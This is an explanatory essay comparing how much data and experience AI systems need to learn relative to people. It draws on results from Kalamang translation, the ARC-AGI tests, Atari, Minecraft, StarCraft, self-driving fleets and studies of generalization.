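| Learner | Material in the prompt | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Long | None | 16.6 |
| Best model in the 2023 test | Parts of the book | 45.8 |
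| Qwen-Long | Whole book | 45.9 |
| Qwen-Long | Half the book | 48.5 |
| Person | Same materials | 57.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole book | 59.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore slightly outscored a person who had studied the same book. The amount of text is also modest. *Cartridges* (2025) puts a medium-length selection from the book, including the full word list, at about 50,000 tokens, or 37,500 words, which a person could read in two and a half hours. This is the best evidence that the data gap can disappear when a trained model learns one more skill.

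The human score in this comparison comes from a single person, and the scoring measures how many letter sequences a translation shares with a reference, which doesn't guarantee that the translation is right. *MiniMax-01*, a report by a rival developer, suggests that other companies' models had probably trained on some Kalamang data, because the developer's own model scored lowest without the book. Even so, Qwen-Long's score nearly tripled when it was given half the book, so most of its skill came from the prompt.

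The models may also learn something narrower from the book than a student does. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) examined individual translations by Gemini and found a case in which the book's sample sentences helped with grammar more than its explanations did. A model that relies on matching new sentences to the samples should do worse on sentences unlike them.

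### People and transformers on the same task

Jacques Pesnot Lerousseau and Christopher Summerfield (2025) controlled the training as well as the test. They taught small transformers and more than 500 people the same task, which was to respond to an item at the end of a sequence. Learners could answer by remembering a pairing from training or by working out the rule from the sequence in view. Many repeated examples encouraged both people and transformers to rely on memory, varied examples encouraged them to infer the rule, and a balanced mixture allowed both strategies. People also did better when the varied examples came early, but transformers did not.

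*Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), a review of work on language in brains and machines, takes the results as evidence that in-context learning is human-like. They suggest that the same kind of experience produces the same kind of learning in people and machines. But the similarity is in the strategy a learner adopts, not the number of examples it needs, so it has little bearing on the size of the efficiency gap.

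### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that Chollet designed to measure learning from very few examples. Each task has a different rule and shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which the second grid follows from the first by that rule. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses harder rules that combine several steps. Each task could be solved by at least two members of the public with no training, but Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, put the average person's score at 60%.

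The best model scored about 3% in May 2025. By February 2026 the best score was 84.6%, and newer models have since passed 90%. The table shows some of the steps, with figures from Vahdati and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), and ARC Prize, which runs the test.

| System | Reported by | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | Late 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
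| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with software from the start-up Poetiq | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |

The competition used different secret tasks from those given to the commercial models, and it limited computing power, so the first row isn't fully comparable with the others.

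On a single puzzle, a person and the model now get the same three examples, and the model does better than the average person. But it uses far more computation than the three examples suggest. On one task from the easier ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning before its answer, and the more powerful Deep Think wrote 138,000. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that even the most efficient frontier models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort on these tasks, though that multiple depends heavily on the price of a person's time. At $20 an hour, $13.62 pays for 41 minutes of work, which is probably longer than most people need for a puzzle.

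Task-specific training is a bigger problem for the comparison. NVARC trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles and also adjusted its parameters to each new puzzle's examples, so it was not learning from the prompt alone. The commercial models may also have trained on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours, yet it referred to the digits by the correct ARC colours in its reasoning. They concluded that its training had included plenty of ARC data, but they could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it raised the score.

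Poetiq also reported 75% with GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* quotes the objection that Poetiq's method may work only on ARC. ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with unfamiliar games, tests a different kind of learning.

Some small networks show how little background knowledge the easier puzzles require. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It trains from scratch on each puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2. The card can do at most about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in that time, which a brain at Carlsmith's central estimate would do in about 35 seconds. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision model trained only on ARC data that reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1. Neither model is a general learner, because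 both have designs suited to grids, but they show that a network can learn a rule from a few examples without training on trillions of tokens if its starting assumptions fit the problem.

### What a prompt cannot hold

A model loses what it learned from the prompt when the session ends, and it can use only what fits in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Gemini 1.5 Pro's window holds a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person hears and reads that much in 375 hours, or about 23 waking days.

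Developers have found ways to make a context window last longer. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with a 175,000-token window. Deleting the oldest text as the window filled made the model lose its early observations. Its score roughly tripled when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed old material instead. A model can also keep notes, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and someone could load those notes into a later session. But notes preserve only what the model put into words, and a pianist's skill or a doctor's ability to recognize a rash would be hard to pass on that way.

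Models also make worse use of long contexts than of short ones. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* tested transformers on prompts that each held examples from a new mathematical function. With few examples, the transformers learned about as efficiently as the best possible learner with the same background knowledge, but their efficiency fell significantly as the context grew. Qwen-Long fits this pattern, since it scored lower with the whole Kalamang book than with half of it.

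The post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* raises a more basic objection. If in-context learning works by choosing among explanations the model already has from training, a longer context window won't help when the right explanation is far from all of them. A person who works on a hard problem for years can develop ideas that nobody had at the start. The Kalamang test can't settle whether in-context learning has this limit, because Kalamang has nouns, verbs and word order like the languages in the training data.

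### Writing the lesson into the parameters

Fine-tuning can teach a model something lasting, but the model may learn surprisingly little from each example. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. One set described fictional celebrities in sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." They then gave the model the description and asked for the name. The model got nearly every answer right with the facts in its prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning.

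In-context learning had a smaller advantage on 2,200 short articles about invented animals and objects. It did moderately better overall, but neither method did well on categories for which the articles gave only one fact. The researchers also had to cut the largest sets to an eighth of their size for the prompt, because the model handled long contexts poorly.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for fine-tuning for only one to five passes over the data, and for using facts that models might have seen in pretraining. Lampinen's team largely avoided the second problem by inventing the facts and checking that the untrained model could only guess. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect fine-tuning to do better when there is more material. If all the examples fit in the context window, a fine-tuned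 model can beat a model that reads them in its prompt only to the extent that the second model fails to use what it has read. When there are too many examples to fit, fine-tuning can gain a real advantage because it can use the rest.

Several groups are trying to combine the flexibility of a prompt with the permanence of fine-tuning. Lampinen's team put the facts in a prompt, had a model rephrase them, reverse them and draw conclusions from them, and then fine-tuned on both the originals and the results. This closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning, and in many cases beat in-context learning. *SIEVE* (2026) divides the Kalamang material into units, such as a single grammar rule or a group of word translations, and trains the knowledge into the model's parameters. *Cartridges* uses the model to turn a long document into a compact representation that can replace it.

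These methods need less data because they use more computation on each document, as a brain may do with each word. So far, they work on facts and documents. Learning a job also requires finding out which of one's own habits cause mistakes, which rewriting a manual can't reveal.

### How much of the gap this removes

A frontier model needs about as many examples as a person to learn one more skill, if a few pages or a book can explain the task and it resembles things the model has seen before. Claims that models always need thousands of examples are therefore out of date. The ARC-AGI-2 scores add some support, but less than a score above 90% suggests, because of the training that may have contributed to them.

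The argument does not shrink the 50,000- to 500,000-fold gap between the words a model trains on and the words a person takes in while growing up. A model may not need all of that text to become able to learn from a prompt, though. The mechanisms for it can appear within 5 billion tokens of training, roughly 20 times the words a person takes in by 18. But nobody has shown how far below trillions of tokens the training text could be cut with the model still able to learn a language from a book.

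The gap also remains for skills that take months to learn. An office worker who takes in 2,000 words an hour for a 2,000-hour year reads or hears about 5.3 million tokens, more than five times a million-token context window, not counting anything else they see or do. The year's experience changes the worker, but a model doing the same job would end the year with its notes and the parameters it started with. Changing those parameters still mostly requires fine-tuning, which takes hundreds or thousands of examples where a person needs a handful.

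## How close do game-playing and driving systems come to human learning speed?

Games are convenient for comparing learning speeds because the software logs every move a learner makes. The most often cited example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, a rank held by the top 200 players in each region.

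### AlphaStar's thousands of years

AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, which amount to 18 years of play at about ten minutes each. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. DeepMind published enough detail to estimate the amount of self-play. Twelve agents trained together for 44 days, each generating about 25,000 new steps a second, and a step covered 0.37 seconds of game time on average. That comes to about 13,300 years of play, or 1,100 years for each agent.

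A talented person can become competitive in less than a year of play, if a year means 8,760 hours at the keyboard (more than four years of full-time practice). AlphaStar's 13,300 years of play are therefore at least 13,000 times as much. Bouchard estimates a ratio of more than 2,500, based on 60,000 years of self-play for AlphaStar and 23 years of play for a professional, which assumes 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. The professional's figure is deliberately too high, but AlphaStar's also looks too high. Each agent trained on its data twice, and even counting every step twice gives only about 27,000 years. With 13,300 years, Bouchard's calculation gives a ratio of about 580.

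Bouchard also argues that a person's advantage continues after training. Some top players believe that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the same few Grandmasters kept playing it and worked out how to beat it. The evidence is anecdotal, but AlphaStar could not have adapted in return because its parameters no longer changed.

DeepMind had little reason to limit how many games AlphaStar played. Its computers produced about 31 hours of StarCraft every second, so AlphaStar's total is the amount of practice one method used when practice was easy to generate. Other researchers have tried to find out how little practice a program needs.

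### Two hours of Atari

Their usual test is Atari 100k, which allows a program 100,000 moves in each of 26 old video games, or about two hours of play per game. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a program that learns each game from scratch within that limit. It does so by building its own model of the game and planning with it:

1. One network turns the picture on the screen into a short list of numbers, called the state.
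2. Another takes a state and a possible move, and predicts the next state and the points the move will earn. This is the learned model of the game.
3. A third network suggests promising moves, and a fourth estimates how many points the program can expect from a given state onwards.
4. Before each move, the program picks eight candidates and spends 16 simulated steps comparing them, dropping the weaker ones as it goes. It then plays the best.
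5. The result of the search becomes a training target for the network that suggests moves, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

The program also uses its improved networks to search stored moments from earlier play again, so it can learn something new from an old mistake without playing more.

Researchers convert scores to a common scale on which random play is 0 and the human reference score is 1. EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. SimPLe, a 2019 program that also learned a model of each game, had a mean of 0.44 and a median of 0.14 with the same amount of play. The table shows some results for individual games.

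| Game | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 99.8 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The first three games supply about half of the total behind the mean, so the median is the better summary. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 games and fell short in 11. It does best where points come quickly and reactions matter, and badly where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. In Private Eye, a detective game of the second kind, none of the programs that Wang and colleagues compared scored above 882. In Freeway, where the player scores only by getting a chicken across a busy road, the first EfficientZero scored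 21.8 points and EfficientZero V2 scored none.

Since 2019, programs have closed the gap with humans in how much real experience they need to learn a typical Atari game. In a minority of games, the gap is still so wide that the program has barely begun to learn after its two hours of play.

### Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft is much harder, because a player has to gather wood, craft a series of better tools and dig deep underground before finding a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported the first program to collect diamonds from scratch, without human examples. It needed up to 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's 20 steps a second. The common comparison with the 20 minutes an experienced player takes to find a diamond overstates the data gap, because that player already knows how to do the task.

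Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. The program first learned to predict the next frames of video from the player's keystrokes and mouse movements. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would achieve something useful, such as crafting a tool. Finally, it tried out actions in scenes generated from its own predictions and reinforced the actions that led to success.

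In 1,000 one-hour attempts, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron one 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. It was trained on about a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent, which learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video and rarely got further than making sticks. When Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4 all of its training video but the players' keystrokes for only 100 hours, it kept most of its accuracy in predicting what an action would do.

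This is a large improvement in sample efficiency, but the program remains far behind a person. Watching the recordings would take 159 days at 16 hours a day, and they show people who already know where to look, so the program can skip most of the exploration. Someone who had watched expert play for that long would probably find a diamond in far more than one attempt in 140.

### What a new player already knows

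People trying an unfamiliar game recognise ladders, expect things to fall and guess that keys open doors. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple platform game in which the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then made versions that removed familiar cues but kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

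| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 |
| Textures hide which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 |
| Platforms and ladders no longer look like one another | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 |
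| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, against about three in the original. Many gave up even though the researchers more than doubled the payment. The average time for everyone who started would therefore have been longer than 20 minutes.

The researchers also compared people with a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game that the agent could solve. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses, while the agent needed about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When the objects were redrawn so that their appearance gave no clue to their purpose, people needed 6,500 presses and the agent's total changed little, so the ratio fell to about 600. Hiding every cue in the larger game made people take 11 times as long. If it had the same effect on the smaller game, the ratio would fall to about 120.

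That last figure is a rough extrapolation, and it doesn't show that people without prior knowledge would learn 120 times as efficiently as the agent. Players of the hardest version still knew which way gravity pulled and what the arrow keys did. When Dubey and colleagues changed gravity and the controls as well, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The agent also used an algorithm from 2017, and programs such as EfficientZero V2 have since learned other games from far less play. So prior knowledge accounts for at least a factor of ten in the gap for this kind of game, and perhaps much more.

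Such knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game with hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and they earned about a quarter as much as a program that moved at random.

### ARC-AGI-3

A program with rich prior knowledge of its own should narrow the gap further, and ARC-AGI-3 tests whether one does. ARC-AGI-2 gives the solver worked examples, but in ARC-AGI-3 the solver has to work out everything, including the rules and the goal, by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, describes 135 games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can click on a cell. The designers ruled out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. Except for the easy opening levels, they rejected any level that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

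When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. It kept only games that met this threshold. An average person would not finish them all.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person needs:

- The baseline for a level, h, is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it.
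- A system that takes a actions earns (h/a)² for the level. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%.
- Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.
- A system gets no credit for levels it doesn't finish, and a cap limits the reward for beating the baseline.

The action count includes the actions a player takes to work out what the game is about. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that squaring the ratio therefore penalises exploration heavily. The count excludes anything that happens inside the model, however long it reasons between moves.

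In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation normally stops a run when a model has used five times the baseline on a level, and a model that finishes just within that limit still earns 4% for the level. A score of 0.5% therefore means that the models failed to finish most levels, rather than finishing them slowly.

Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness passes on only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two harnesses.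 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

Memory accounts for much of the difference. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter. OpenAI showed the same effect in July with Sol, which solved all six levels of a game. On the official software, no frontier model had got past the first level. People remember what they did a minute ago, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with them, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

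According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence that a frontier model can learn a small, unfamiliar game from as little experience as a person. It is much stronger evidence than the Atari results because Astra had to discover the goal, which EfficientZero V2 failed to do in Private Eye.

There are two reasons for caution. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or $340 for each of its 55 games. A person paid $20 an hour would cost less than $7 for a 20-minute session, so Astra cost at least 50 times as much for the same result. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and it made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones to make this harder. Nothing published so far shows how much of Astra's skill came from such training.

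### Learning to drive

Driving is a harder test than any of these games because mistakes can kill people and practice on real roads happens only in real time. A teenager learns to drive in 20 to 30 hours. By mid-2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with the company's supervised driving software on. The table converts these distances to hours at 30 miles an hour and compares them with 30 hours of lessons and with the 93,000 hours that a 16-year-old has been awake.

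| Fleet | Miles | Hours | Divided by lessons | Divided by waking life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 200 million | 6.7 million | 220,000 | 72 |
| Tesla | 10 billion | 330 million | 11 million | 3,600 |

Counting the teenager's whole life cuts the ratios by a factor of 3,100, but they may still be too high because a company need not train on every uneventful mile its fleet drives. Many of the miles also serve to check that the system is safe. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so a company needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars have a lower death rate. A newly licensed teenager has not met that standard either, and crashes much more often than an experienced driver. However, the table omits the billions of simulated miles that Waymo also trains on, which would raise the ratios.

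The car's computer may explain part of the remaining difference, because the whole driving model has to fit in its memory. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times as many, though the comparison is loose because much of the brain is not used for driving. Larger models generally need less data, so a company with a small model has to train it on more driving.

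Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with Waymo's data is unfair. He proposes instead giving any known general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing algorithm could then drive like a person, because if one could, somebody would have used this method, which would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

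His first point is right, judging by what has been demonstrated so far. The second is weaker, since a company that already has a fleet and needs a very reliable driver has little reason to try such an experiment, and the resulting model might not fit in a car. One sceptic who debated him gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, which is less than a fifth of a 16-year-old's waking life but almost 600 times as long as the lessons. Even if the guess is right, the model would match the teenager on total experience but not on the extra practice needed to learn one more skill.

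### Does imagined practice count?

The results from EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 depend on counting only real experience. Byrnes objects to this when comparing machines with people. He notes that AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that it needed only 100 games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, he would find that interesting, but he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

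EfficientZero V2's settings imply about 4,100 simulated steps for every real move. For each one, the program updates its networks once, using 256 stored moments, and searches each of those moments again with 16 simulated steps. Two hours of real play therefore come with roughly ten months of simulated play. The program learns from this simulated play, although it consists of short branches rather than complete games.

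Leaving out EfficientZero V2's practice inside its learned model also makes it hard to justify counting AlphaStar's self-play, which took place entirely inside a computer too. AlphaStar practised on the game itself, while EfficientZero V2 had to learn how each game behaved from two hours of play. Learning an accurate enough model from so little play is a real achievement in sample efficiency, but the practice inside the model is closer to what AlphaStar did.

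People may also practise in imagination. Byrnes replies that a person who replays a memory or plays chess in their head mostly stops attending to the outside world, so this practice replaces new experience rather than adding to it. Another participant in the debate suggested that the brain might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes thinks this is implausible, and neither offered a measurement.

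How quickly people learn games supports Byrnes here. A player who finished Dubey's original game in just under two minutes would have needed about 130 hours of imagined play to match EfficientZero V2's ratio of imagined to real play. The brain would have had to simulate the game 4,000 times faster than it was happening, while also playing it. It is much more likely that the player recognised the key and the door. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 look more like the player's than EfficientZero's do, since Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and needed few attempts. However, it also did a lot of computing between moves.

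How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. For a company that trains robots or cars, each real hour and each crash costs money, so replacing real practice with imagined practice is a gain, even at 4,000 imagined steps for each real one. But a test of whether machines have found a learning method as good as the brain's should count both real and imagined practice. By that count, the Atari programs have replaced much of their gap in data with a gap in computation. Imagined practice also has a limit that more computing power can't remove. A simulator learned from fleet video will be least reliable in situations the fleet has rarely met, which are the ones where a driver most needs practice.

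## Is the human advantage better generalization rather than fewer examples?

The amount of practice, real or imagined, that a learner needs to reach a certain score doesn't measure how well the learner copes when the task changes. Several researchers think people's main advantage is in handling such changes. On their view, even if a person and a model studied the same number of examples and reached the same score, the person would apply the lesson more reliably to new cases.

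### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. On 25 November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever said that models resemble the first, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

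Sutskever thinks this helps explain why models do so well on hard tests and then make elementary mistakes at work. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second bug, and when told about that one, bring back the first. He suspects that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the published tests, which raises scores faster than the underlying ability. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary, offers the simpler explanation that the tests never measured usefulness, and calls for researchers to write better ones. If so, the mismatch between scores and usefulness is weak evidence about how models learn.

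Evolution might also explain why people generalize well. Sutskever accepts this for seeing, hearing and moving, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. He rejects it for mathematics and programming because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared us. Since we learn these reliably too, he concludes that people may have a better way of learning. But evolution could still have helped with mathematics. The abilities that Chollet considers innate include a sense of small numbers, basic geometry and expectations about how objects behave, and a learner can build a good deal of mathematics on those. Sutskever also said that he has ideas about what models lack but can't discuss them, so nobody outside his company can check them.

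### Chollet's definition and Branwen's puzzle

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficient skill learning. Its measure accounts for a learner's prior knowledge and experience, and for how hard it is to generalize from that experience to the tasks.

Chollet's formal version separates the learner from what it learns. The learner practises a task and produces a "skill program", a fixed set of abilities for that task, which is then scored in new situations. A developer can get a high score by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge, so a good skill program doesn't imply an intelligent learner. To compare two learners, Chollet would start them with similar knowledge, give them similar amounts of practice on tasks they could not know in advance, and see which became more skilled. He presented this as a useful definition rather than the only true one. The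 speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accept that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubt that it covers everything people mean by the word.

Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes a puzzle that counting examples can't resolve. Networks look about as sample-efficient as people in many narrow comparisons, including the newborn chicks and the Kalamang grammar book, yet they need enormous training sets and still make baffling errors on things they have seen many times. Image networks also remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with changes that a person hardly notices but that make the network give a wrong answer. Branwen wrote that more than a decade of proposed fixes had failed.

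Branwen suspects that brains give up memory in exchange for general rules. GPT-3 could memorise whole pages after training on them once, which almost nobody can do by reading. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian famous for remembering nearly everything, struggled to recognise faces because he remembered exactly how each had looked before. These anecdotes suggest a trade-off, but Branwen also cites experiments in which memorising more helped people understand more. He proposes training very large networks on little data as a remedy, though he calls the idea "unlikely".

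### Same practice, different transfer

An invented example shows why learning quickly and transferring well are different abilities. Ana and Ben each study the same 100 problems about trains travelling at constant speeds, while Carla studies 1,000 train problems. All three then take a test with similar problems, which change only the numbers, and altered problems, which ask about taps filling a bath but need the same method.

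| Learner | Practice problems | Score on similar problems | Score on altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Ben | 100 | 95 | 40 |
| Carla | 1,000 | 90 | 80 |

Ben is the best student on the similar problems, but he keeps 42% of his score on the altered ones, while Ana keeps 89% of hers. Carla learns ten times more slowly than Ana but transfers what she learns just as well.

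Generalizing better and learning from fewer examples can look the same if we count only the total data. Suppose a job involves ten kinds of problem. Ben needs 100 examples of each kind, while Ana can handle all ten after 100 examples of the first. Ben appears to learn ten times more slowly because he needs 1,000 examples in total, even though he learned each kind as quickly as Ana learned the first. Some of the data gap between models and people may likewise come from models transferring poorly between kinds of problem.

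### Hundreds of experts for each skill

Patel describes something similar in training models for office work. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, grading criteria and explanations of their reasoning. Data companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. The industry earns billions of dollars a year. Developers need the experts partly because reinforcement learning can strengthen a good solution only if the model sometimes produces one.

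This spending comes after pretraining, so it can't be fully explained by models lacking the early learning people get in childhood. But we can't tell from the spending whether models learn slowly or transfer badly. A developer who has to buy market research after buying legal documents has a model that transfers badly, while one who needs thousands of examples of the same filing has a model that learns slowly. Patel's evidence also shows what developers buy, which may be more than their models need, since even a small gain in reliability can be worth hiring another hundred experts when millions of people use a model.

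In the interview, Patel also raised the difficulty of teaching a model at all. A senior researcher can show a junior one some code and talk through a problem, and the junior picks up a way of thinking. A model usually needs a task with an answer that software can check, and a training plan made for it. Sutskever's explanation is that people have a reliable sense of how well they are doing, an estimate that reinforcement learning researchers call a value function. With one, a learner driver can recognize a bad turn without an examiner in the car, and a model could abandon a bad approach long before the final grade. But Sutskever added that a value function only makes training faster, and that anything achieved with one is possible without it. By his account, it would therefore help more with sample efficiency than with generalization.

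### Levers and an invented verb

To separate the two abilities, an experiment has to change the task after the learner has mastered it. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle with seven levers and a locked door. The player has 30 attempts to find three combinations that work. On each attempt, the player moves two levers and then tries the door. In one version, a single lever frees three others, any of which then unlocks the door. In the other, any of three levers frees the same fourth lever, which unlocks the door. The levers' positions and colours change from puzzle to puzzle, but the pattern stays the same.

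The researchers gave four models the puzzle as text. They then showed the models written solutions to an earlier puzzle with the same pattern and tested them on a new one. They compared the results with human data from a 2018 study. The table shows the average number of attempts.

| Learner | Without earlier solutions | With experience of a similar puzzle | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33.0% |
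| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | −10.5% |

The models needed no more attempts than people on an unfamiliar puzzle, and three of the four needed clearly fewer. People gained more from having seen the pattern before, and among the models only Gemini's improvement was statistically reliable. Having seen the pattern also helped people find their first solution sooner, whereas any benefit to the models came only after they had found one solution in the new puzzle.

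This is good evidence that learning faster does not always mean transferring better, although measuring improvement as a percentage favours the slower learner. Finding three solutions takes at least three attempts, so Gemini had less room to improve. Counting only the attempts above three, people improved by 39% and Gemini by 29%, a much smaller difference. Gemini still needed about half as many attempts as people. The conditions also differed, because the people had played the earlier puzzle and the models had only read its solutions.

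Some models solved fewer puzzles from images than from text. GPT-5.2 solved all the puzzles of one type and 67% of the other from text, but only 39% and 10% from images alone. Gemini solved every puzzle in both formats.

Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested transfer in grammar with an invented verb, "blork". People and models learned from active sentences which nouns could be its subject and which could be its object. The test used passive sentences, such as "The ball has been blorked by the boy", where the two nouns swap positions. In one experiment, the things that blorked were all white and the things that were blorked were all red. No English verb works like that, so a learner could not succeed by treating "blork" as another word for "drink" or "kick".

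People did almost as well on passive sentences as on active ones, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference. Every model did worse on the passives. The models handled them only when the nouns suggested a familiar meaning, with people as subjects and drinks as objects.

The result suggests that these models tie grammar to particular words more closely than people do. But the largest had only 2.8 billion parameters, and all of them learned the verb by fine-tuning. Lampinen's team found that a model can fail to reverse a fact it learned by fine-tuning but succeed when the fact is in its prompt. A frontier model that read the active sentences in its prompt might handle the passive easily.

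### Brittle results at the frontier

Frontier models still fail at some tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 17 visual tasks, such as counting the connected shapes in a picture, with five problems each. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six leading models, solving nine of the 85 problems (10.6%) and none in 11 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. The models tended to solve different problems from one another.

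These scores show how uneven the models' abilities are, but they aren't clean evidence of poor transfer. Nobody taught the models a visual skill and then changed the task, and their errors may come from how they take in images. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since that test.

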